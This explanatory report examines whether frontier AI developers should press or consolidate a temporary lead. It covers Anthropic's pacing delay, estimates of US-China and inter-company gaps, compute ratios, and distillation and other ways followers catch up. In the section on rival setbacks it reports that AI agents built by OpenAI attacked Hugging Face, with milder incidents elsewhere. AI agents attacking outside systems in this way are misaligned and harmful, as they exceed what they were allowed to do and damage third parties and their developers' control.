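# Whether leading AI developers should press a temporary lead or consolidate it

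## What does it mean to press a lead or to consolidate it?

A few companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI systems, which together are called the frontier. A developer's lead is the gap between its best system and the next developer's, measured in months of progress or as a ratio of computing power. Leads between companies have so far been short. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* recounts that OpenAI looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, that Google then overtook it with its Gemini models, and that by the spring of 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had passed OpenAI in revenue from business customers.

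Suppose that one developer is four months ahead and its nearest rival halts a large training run. The rival may have caught its model doing something dangerous, lost access to chips or botched the run. Whatever the cause, the leader now has more time and must decide how to use it. It decides separately what its researchers work on, what its computers run and when its products come out. It therefore has more choices than the two presented in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, which are to slow down and risk falling behind or to press ahead and risk losing control.

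### Pressing, consolidating and spending

To press a temporary lead is to use it to develop faster and widen the gap, hoping to gain an advantage that rivals cannot reverse. The leader keeps its best people on capability research, puts as much compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) as it can into the next training run, and immediately uses its newest model to work on the design of its successor.

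That last step, recursive self-improvement, would bring the largest gain. It means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, so that each advance helps produce the next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was starting to happen across the industry. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, uses the term more strictly, for a model that builds better versions of itself without human guidance. The argument is that if one company got there first, a lead of months could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to get its way against all rivals combined.

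A developer pressing its lead may release a new model early to win customers, or it may let only its own researchers use the model. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, so a late release is weak evidence of restraint.

A developer that consolidates protects the position it holds. It moves engineers to security and safeguards, uses more of its compute to serve paying customers, and releases products once the protections around them are ready. Much of the work is blocking the ways rivals can catch up cheaply. The best known of these is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to a Russian news report, *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), Amodei does not see distillation as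 a serious commercial threat to Anthropic and worries more about a copy that inherits dangerous abilities without the restraints.

The cruder route is to steal a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, since whoever has them can run the model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and is replacing outside software with its own. The maker of an open-weight model gives up this defence, because anyone can download the weights and run them.

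Spending a lead is one form of consolidation: the leader accepts a smaller gap in return for time to do safety work. Part of that work is alignment, which means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend. Anthropic offers the most detailed recent example. On 30 November 2026 it announced that pretraining of its next models, the long and costly first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, would start in January and not in November. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists what came with the delay:

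- Staff: dozens of technical employees had already left the core capability teams for alignment, security and safeguards work. More than 100 others were following, several of the most senior capabilities leads among them.
- Compute: the large training run waits at least six weeks. Each new model that pushes the frontier forward must also sit out a two-week wait before Anthropic's researchers may use it to make later models more capable.
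- Releases: general release of new frontier models stops until the filters against misuse improve, and some launches have slipped.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much of this is a real sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. A reader who commented on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Tech Trenches concedes, however, that Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow the company's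 gains relative to competitors.

In practice a developer rarely does only one of these things. Anthropic kept selling new models while it postponed the big training run, with releases in September and November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports alongside the delay that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Amodei calls his policy pacing, which means deliberately running frontier development below its maximum speed. He says explicitly that it does not mean halting training. A company can therefore pace itself and still move faster than it did the year before.

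### Two contests at once

Every frontier developer in the United States is in two races. It competes with other companies, most of them American, and it is on the same side as those American companies in the national race against China. Amodei referred to both races when he explained why six weeks mattered. He said American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

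The contest among American companies has different rules from the contest between American and Chinese developers. A single US law could slow all the American companies together, but it wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so there Washington relies on export controls on chips and whatever it can negotiate with Beijing. Arguments about one contest often don't apply to the other. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", he gave a reason against slowing the whole American industry, which has little bearing on whether Anthropic can accept losing six weeks to OpenAI.

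The same act can also move a company's lead over its competitors and the national lead in opposite directions. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic turned away firms under Chinese control. That cost the company sales but arguably protected the American lead, since fewer Chinese firms could use and learn from its models. An American company that publishes an open-weight model to win users from its competitors may gain ground at home, but it also gives Chinese developers a strong model for free. A speed limit on all American companies would leave their ranking roughly unchanged, and if it reduced either lead, it would be the national one. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the national lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

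Delayed releases are the least obvious case. A company that holds back a finished model loses customers to American rivals whose models are on sale. But Chinese developers benefit from American work they can see and copy. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream. The term covers everything a follower gains by coming second, including distillation, methods that others have already proven, and training data that gets cheaper with age. Suppose, as ChinaTalk does for illustration, that drafting is worth about six months of progress to China. If American companies then hold their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from. The American lead over China may therefore hardly change, even though the company that delayed has given up its own lead.

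Amodei describes a similar tension in the competition between companies, where a lead is both useful for safety and part of the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that a leading company can do more than a follower to move the rest of the industry towards better safety practice, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

### When a rival stumbles

A setback is any event that slows one rival, and the leader's best response depends on which kind it is.

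A voluntary safety pause is the easiest to misread. The rival can end it at any time, so the extra room may vanish without warning. The pause is also evidence about the leader's own models, because a leader that shares the rival's methods probably shares some of its problems. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI halted part of its frontier training after agents it had built attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. Amodei responded that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, because similar but milder incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Still, no rule requires companies to hold their positions. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared that August to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake,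 but added that AI had no formal agreement of this kind.

When a rival's training run fails for technical reasons, the leader has to guess at the cause, because the rival has good reason to keep it secret. The run may have failed because of a fault in the rival's own code or data, in which case the rival will fix it and return. Or the rival may have reached a limit of the approach that everyone uses, in which case a leader that puts its compute into a bigger run of the same type will probably reach that limit too.

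When a law or government order causes the setback, its effect depends on whom it binds. An order against one company opens a gap between companies but barely affects the national lead as long as the others continue. A general rule reduces the national lead but barely changes the gaps between companies. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. That would slow the American leader and its American rivals, but not Chinese developers.

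Losing chips does more lasting harm, though less than one might expect from the raw numbers. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so a developer's lead depends on the ratio of its compute to its rival's, not the difference. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times the compute of Chinese ones and that this alone should yield a lead of about 13 months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if the relation holds evenly across that range, a developer that loses half its chips falls back a little over three months and stays there until it replaces them.

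If sabotage has set a rival back, for example by damaging a data centre or corrupting a training run, the leader's response depends on who did it. If it was a third party, the leader may be the next target, so security comes before speed. If it was the leader's own government, the rival's government has a motive to retaliate in kind, and the leader's data centres are the natural target.

### Why a gap from a setback may close quickly

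A rival that halts a big training run keeps its staff, chips, data and customers, so it can resume later. Its research also continues during the halt. Amodei acknowledges in a note to his essay that smaller experiments continue at Anthropic and will win back some of the lost time, though by no means all. When the run restarts, the rival can also use whatever the leader has revealed in the meantime.

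In a hypothetical case, a rival stops its main run for six weeks but keeps making a third of its normal progress through small experiments, so the gap grows by four weeks. After the restart, it copies what the leader has already proven and moves a fifth faster than the leader, recovering one week in every five and all four weeks after twenty. By contrast, a rival with a sixteenth of the leader's compute faces the same shortage in the next run and the one after that, and restarting does not end it.

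One argument for the opposite view is that if AI systems are already speeding up the leader's research, a pause now forgoes more progress than it used to. A company working at twice last year's speed that stops for six weeks loses as much progress as it would have made in twelve weeks a year ago. If it instead used those weeks to improve the systems that do its research, it could become faster as well as extend its lead, and its rival would then have to do more than return to its old pace to keep up.

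### Four quantities

Whether to press or consolidate a lead depends on four quantities. This grouping is meant to organize the question and does not come from any single author. Each quantity has one value for competition between companies and another for competition between countries.

The size of a developer's lead limits how much time it can give up without falling behind. If its rival continues at the same pace, a developer four months ahead can stop completely for three months and still be one month ahead, but a developer two months ahead would end up one month behind. A summary from Fudan University relays the practical objection to stopping alone, which is that a laboratory that halts while its competitors advance falls behind technically and commercially and does not achieve its safety aim either.

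The faster a lead shrinks, the less time its holder will have left to use later. A four-month lead that shrinks by half a month every month lasts eight months, whether or not its holder has done anything useful with it. Some people conclude that the leader should develop AI faster to stay ahead, and others that it should use the lead for safety work while it still exists.

It also matters how long adequate safeguards take. Anthropic's delay is six weeks and can be extended. Amodei wrote in his September essay that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if used well. That is longer than any lead he thinks one American company has over another, and two years is longer than any lead he thinks the United States has over China. This is one reason he asks rivals to slow down together.

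The last quantity is how long a lead must hold before it becomes decisive. If a few months of recursive self-improvement would be enough, a developer with a short lead might reach that point before its rivals caught up. If it would take years, pressing the lead would bring the same developer some revenue and reputation, but its rivals would catch up long before the advantage became permanent.

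## How large are the leads today?

By late 2026 most estimates put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. American companies' leads over each other are shorter, and some are smaller than the measurement error. Researchers can't observe a lead directly, so they estimate it from test scores and release dates. Their estimates differ partly because they use different methods.

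### From test scores to months

The tests are benchmarks, standard sets of tasks such as mathematics problems or faults in real software. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so researchers combine many of them. The usual tool is item response theory, a statistical method that originally served to compare students who sat examinations. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

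P(success) = σ(θ − δ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) uses this formula. The research organisation Epoch AI uses a similar one for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models of similar ability.

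According to Epoch AI, the highest score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-point lead equals roughly six months of progress.

A lead can be measured in time by looking backward, as how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability, or forward, as how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. The two measures are equal if both improve at the same steady rate. Otherwise they can differ, because the backward measure is the gap in points divided by the leader's past speed, while the forward measure is the same gap divided by the follower's future speed. For example, if the gap is seven points, a leader that gained 14 points a year was at the follower's level six months ago, but a follower that gains only ten points a year will need more than eight months to catch up.

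In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated both gaps for Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. Early benchmark results gave it a score of about 155.5 on Epoch's index, between the scores of two OpenAI models released 5.3 and 4.4 months earlier. Looking back, Kimi K3 was therefore about five months behind.

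In April Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimated at 161 points. The trend line through the best Chinese models was projected to reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview came out, with a margin of error from just under nine months to just over 14. Separate trend lines for Moonshot and its Chinese rival Z.ai each gave a lag of a little under nine months.

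Most published figures are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader passed the follower's present level. Mythos Preview did not change the backward-looking figure, because a leader's jump ahead does not alter the date on which it passed that level. A leader that wants to know how long it could stand still before a rival matched its best model needs the forward-looking gap, which is less certain because it is a forecast.

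Estimates of these leads are also less exact than they seem. The 90 percent range for Kimi K3's score ran from 153.9 to 158.2. At a rate of 14 points a year, that 4.3-point range equals nearly four months of progress, almost as much as the gap itself. Epoch AI fits its index to all the data together, so new results can also slightly change older models' published scores.

### How far China trails the United States

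Epoch AI has tracked the gap between American and Chinese models since 2023. In that time, every model at the top of its index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The average seems to predate the strong Chinese releases of 2026.

Some of that range comes from timing. A follower's gap is smallest on the day it releases a model and then widens until its next release, provided the leader keeps improving. Kimi K3 appeared a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ranked third in the world on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth by September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released new models. Measuring only in July would have made the Chinese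 position look unusually strong.

The measured size of a lead can depend even more on the choice of benchmarks than on the date. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model matched American ones that were only two months old.

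CAISI's results on individual benchmarks show where the six-month disagreement comes from. On three sets of mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model solved 96 or 97 percent, against 96 to 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap was much larger on two tests that DeepSeek's report did not include. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On the non-public part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, the scores were 46 and 79 percent. When CAISI combined all nine benchmarks, GPT-5.5 led by 460 points on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

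Although CAISI is a US government agency and not a neutral judge of Chinese models, its figure is more credible than DeepSeek's. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of them were not public, which matters because a developer can train towards a published test. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* compares public benchmarks to take-home exams, on which cheating is fairly easy.

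The gap also differs from one skill to another. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model, released in June 2026, level with an American model about six months older in overall capability, but with one about four months older in finding and exploiting software weaknesses. On these cyber skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, similarly puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The low end of that range comes from short exercises. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that GLM-5.2 was 4.3 months behind on 70 narrow tests and somewhat further behind on long simulated attacks.

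Kimi K3 shows the same weakness on long tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports its results on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. In a second test, on 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choice on the target. The leading American models did so in 20 cases on average.

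Neither institute gave a gap in months in its text. Converting their results into months would require a wide margin of error, because Kimi K3's overall cyber score was based only on the browser test.

In autumn 2026 the gap seems to have stopped shrinking. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, reports Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August model, was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and projects that the gap could reach nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and find distillation harder. Part of the apparent widening comes from a recent change in Artificial Analysis's method, which lowered Chinese models' scores somewhat.

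Officials have tended to name longer leads. In June, David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). President Trump has claimed a year to a year and a half. His range is about twice Epoch's average, and only its lower end falls within the largest gap Epoch has recorded. It is closer to scaling01's forward-looking estimate, whose margin of error also extends past a year.

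### Models that companies hold back

Nearly all these estimates are based on public release dates. If American companies wait longer than Chinese companies to release finished models, the estimates understate the American lead by the difference between the two delays. For example, if an American company uses a model internally for three months before release and a Chinese company releases its model after one month, the true lead is two months longer than the measured one.

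ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's seven for this reason, for a total of nine. The two months are a personal estimate, based on the long internal use of American models and on evidence that Chinese developers tend to rush to release theirs. Only a few internal release dates are public. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, but scaling01 cautions that it may not have been the version Anthropic later described in its documentation. That gap would support adding at most about six weeks, and less if the Chinese model in the comparison was also used internally before its release.

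The date from which to measure a lead depends on what companies are competing for. Public release is the better date for a contest over customers or over what rivals can copy, because outsiders cannot buy or imitate a hidden model. If the contest is to be first to use AI to speed up research, the lead should be measured from the day a company's own researchers get the model. The American lead is probably longer in this second contest, but outsiders can only guess by how much.

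### Leads between companies

Individual models lose the top position quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led Epoch AI's index for about a year. According to Epoch, the next-longest stay at the top was just over three months, by OpenAI's o1. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch's count of 17 changes of leader between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median stay at the top in that period was about seven weeks.

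These numbers make company leads look shorter than they are, because Epoch AI counted a change at the top even when a company replaced its own best model. Epoch AI lists the early record-holders among reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer: o1-mini, o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. All but the Gemini model are OpenAI's, so two of the four changes happened inside one company. OpenAI held the record for more than six months, from September 2024 to the end of March 2025, and Google then held it for 16 days.

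The margins are thin too. Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with 161 points, against 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, as ProPakistani reports. At the usual rate of progress, a one-point gain takes less than four weeks. Fable 5's score from scaling01 is 160, with a range from 158 to 165, so it was not possible to tell from the data which model was better.

In July Fable 5 also led the Artificial Analysis index, with GPT-5.6 Sol second. Anthropic still had the top model in late November, but it had needed a new one, Fable 5.2, to stay first. Artificial Analysis changed its method in between, so the scores can't show whether Anthropic's margin over OpenAI grew.

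An American company can also be behind a Chinese one while the United States is ahead, because the national lead is the gap between the best model on each side. In July, scaling01 found Google's models behind the leading Chinese ones on the Artificial Analysis index. By late November Google was ahead of them again, according to Tom's Hardware. A company in Google's position that summer could not have used a seven-month estimate of the American lead to judge how much time it could give up.

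### Computing power

The compute gap is much larger than the capability gap, and two different ratios for it are in use. Parrack (2026) puts the US advantage over China at about 9 to 1 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought. This ratio compares whole countries, so it includes the compute that runs AI for businesses, the public and potentially the military, as well as the compute that laboratories use for research.

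The Institute for Progress's ratio of 16 to 1, by contrast, compares only the top American developers with the Chinese developers. ChinaTalk explains that the Chinese side already includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Both ratios can be right if the top developers control a larger share of American compute than of Chinese compute. As a hypothetical example, if the United States had 900 units of compute and China had 100, the national ratio would be 9 to 1. If the top American developers controlled 480 of their country's units and the top Chinese developers controlled 30 of theirs, the ratio between developers would be 16 to 1. Differences in method may also explain part of the discrepancy.

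Parrack also gives a ratio of about 3.5 to 1 between one leading American developer and one Chinese counterpart. It is lower, presumably because several large developers share the American total. Washington can use the ratios of 9 or 16 to 1 when it considers a rule for the whole industry. But a single company considering moving half its compute to safety work has to start from 3.5 to 1, and the move would leave it with less than twice the compute of its Chinese counterpart for other work.

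Counting chips would give yet another result, because the chips differ so much. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 petaflops, or two thousand trillion operations a second, in its fastest mode. Nvidia's Rubin reaches 50 petaflops when running finished models. By that measure, it would take 25 of the Huawei chips to match one Rubin, ignoring differences in memory and software.

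Parrack concludes that the American lead of several years in compute matters more than the lead of a few months in research. But more compute doesn't speed up research proportionally, and Chinese developers can partly make up for their shortage by distilling American models. This helps explain why the measured capability gap is only about half the 13 months that the Institute for Progress would expect from compute alone.

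### Is a gap of months a tie?

Some observers think the capability gap between the US and China has become negligible. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* says that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", since Anthropic's top model led by 2.7 percent in March. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the year before. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) claimed it was about 3 percent. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued after the release of Kimi K3 that China had caught up, and contrasts his view with the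 conventional estimate of a six- to eight-month gap.

A percentage gap between two models doesn't show how many months apart they are. On an easy benchmark, two models a year apart may both score above 95 percent. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by three points or less on the mathematics tests but by 34 points on PortBench, so an average weighted toward mathematics would show them nearly tied. Less than two months after China Daily published its figure of 3 percent, the best Chinese model scored 28 percent below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. The two figures probably measure different things, and neither shows when China would catch up.

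Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trails depend on the index. The blogger scaling01 put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. scaling01 attributes the difference to the weight Artificial Analysis gives to short coding problems and to agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. These make up 58 percent of its index, which in the blogger's view makes it a measure of everyday usefulness. If that is right, Fedasiuk's argument had some merit for the market in ordinary office and programming work, at least in July, but less for cyberattacks or difficult mathematics.

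Even there, models with equal scores can need different amounts of computing. thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that all the model's benchmark results come from its maximum effort setting, which typically uses far more text, and therefore more computing, than its American competitors do in similar tests. A country short of chips can run fewer copies of such a model. Not every Chinese model has this disadvantage. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

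A more serious version of the objection is that six months is very little, even if China is that far behind. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times. How much a six-month gap matters depends on how fast models improve. By scaling01's figure, the length of software task that the best models can complete half the time doubles about every four months. At that rate, a follower six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long as the leader can. If the doubling took a year, the follower could handle tasks about 70 percent as long. thezvi, who put Kimi K3 at least four and more likely six months behind, made the same point, writing that the gap had fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

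Better measurements may not settle the argument in Washington. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people there how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. She reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that none of them had a clear answer, and that the policies she looked at implied a larger lead was always better. She attributes much of this to fear of losing a race. That fear leads people to treat China's electricity, engineers or data as signs that it is about to catch up, even while capability scores still put it months behind.

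## What makes a lead shrink or last?

American developers' lead over Chinese ones has averaged about seven months since 2023 and has not grown steadily, even though the Americans have far more computing power. Chinese researchers' own work is part of the reason. The rest is that Chinese developers learn from the American companies' models, copy their methods and use the same chips.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's AI capability into a home-grown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. A leading American developer can do little about the home-grown part but can try to cut off the rest. How much it would gain depends on which routes by which capability reaches China matter most.

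### Distillation

Distillation has more evidence behind it than any other way of copying a stronger model. A developer picks a skill and sends the stronger model many tasks that require it. The developer records the answers and, where possible, the reasoning behind them, then trains its own model to reproduce both.

This saves money because the stronger model's developer has already paid for the expensive training. American companies teach their models difficult skills largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, such techniques now take more than half of American companies' computing resources, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A company that distils a stronger model gets the successful attempts without paying for the failed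 ones. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

Chinese companies distil from American models on a large scale. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts to exchange over 16 million messages with Claude (Toner, 2026). MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and, according to ChinaTalk, concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming work over many steps. By September Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months. The think tank CNAS (2026) says the gains spread because other Chinese developers can distil from the first company's model.

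Message counts indicate how much effort companies put into distillation but don't measure how much they gained from it. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, cited by Hindustan Times, thinks China's gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. But *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls the effect oversold. It accepts that outputs from frontier models give a new model a good start in learning to reason, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan similarly argued that distillation improves models only to a limited extent, and pointed to original Chinese research that American scientists recognise. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges that the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February had a very mixed impact. Much distillation is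 routine work, such as refining existing data, that any of several companies' models could do.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, comes closest to providing a test of whether distillation matters. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. Distillation therefore seems to matter even to a company with plenty of talent and money, although his account doesn't show how many months of progress it provides. Zhang said he refused because a company that distils can keep closing the gap but will struggle to overtake.

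### Other ways to catch up

Some followers catch up without using the leader's model. Once a company shows that something is possible, its rivals know the effort is worthwhile, and they may work out the method from limited public information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. Several companies also released their own reasoning models after OpenAI released o1. But Epoch AI doubts that what followers learn this way makes up for having a tenth of the leader's compute.

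Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that companies constantly hire away their competitors' top researchers and question them about technical secrets. The group thinks these and other leaks are why no big company in either country is more than about a year ahead of the rest. It does not estimate the effect of staff moves alone. Staff moves probably matter most among American companies, whose researchers can change employers without changing countries. A company could isolate its staff to prevent leaks, but the group expects many would then quit.

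A follower can also wait for prices to fall. Frontier companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Months later, vendors often sell the same material more widely and far more cheaply. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, one of two identical companies waits, pays a tenth of the price, gets the same training results, and can spend the savings elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured the real discount.

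A rival that stole a model's weights would immediately match that model, though it would still need chips to run it and researchers to build the next one. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND study to argue that frontier companies are not on track to secure themselves against a state, and concludes that the United States can't rely on its lead until they are. The argument is based on a judgement about the companies' defences rather than a measurement of past thefts.

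An open-weight release lets anyone legally download the model's weights. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Any developer with enough chips can therefore start from roughly where the frontier was four months ago, so even a small competitor that does no frontier research is never very far behind a leading American company.

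The last route is access to American chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* projects that they will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some legally, including more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 that fall just under the export limits. Smugglers bring in others. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, mentions federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others over diverting servers worth $2.5 billion.

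Renting is the main way Chinese companies get access to American chips. American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so these companies rent computing time in data centres abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives in suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

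### From compute to months

The Institute for Progress, or IFP, has tried to put compute and distillation on the same scale. Its estimate that a 16-fold compute advantage should give a lead of about 13 months rests on how capability has grown with compute in the past, and implies about 3.25 months for each doubling:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

According to ChinaTalk, IFP then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that distillation shortens the gap by about 6.5 months. That equals two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The remaining gap is 6.5 months, close to the average Epoch AI has measured.

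By this arithmetic, the United States would gain only about three months by doubling its compute while China's stayed the same, and twice as much by ending distillation. For the national lead, this favours protecting what American companies have already built before trying to outspend China. But the argument depends heavily on the 6.5-month estimate, for which IFP had little evidence. The estimate also fits IFP's policy programme, which includes government help against distillation.

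Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a different conversion, in which a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage would produce a lead of 14 to 29 months. If distillation is still worth a fourfold increase in chips, it would halve that lead to between seven and 14 months. Only the low end is near the measured average, so the evidence favours the lower estimate of how much lead compute provides.

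MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls after someone first reaches it. One way of averaging the data gives a 16-fold fall each year, and another gives 60-fold. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would then reach the leader's present level in 12 months at the slower rate and in about eight at the faster one. These figures probably already include some distillation, because they come from the models that followers actually built, so it would be a mistake to subtract another 6.5 months from them.

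ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, since followers also benefit from cheaper data, leaked techniques and theft. It estimates that without drafting, China would be about 13 to 14 months behind. That matches the lead IFP expects from compute, but only when measured from public release dates. ChinaTalk adds two months for models held back from release, which brings the gap to more than 15 months, longer than IFP's relation predicts from a 16-fold compute advantage. Both estimates can be right if each doubling of compute adds nearly four months to the lead, or if Chinese developers are also behind for reasons unrelated to chips.

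### Blocking distillation

To prevent distillation, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, use automatic filters to flag attempts to extract it, and check any reasoning that customers send back. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation. The company says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90 to 99 percent less data. OpenAI reports that testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 percent to less than 1 percent.

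Neither figure measures the effect on Chinese models. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, so part of the drop may come from distillers who have learned to hide better. A large cut can also leave a lot of data. If Chinese companies collected 180 million messages before, a 90 percent reduction would leave them 18 million, more than the total Anthropic reported in February. A 99 percent reduction would leave 1.8 million, still more than twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, although matching a frontier model takes far more data than that.

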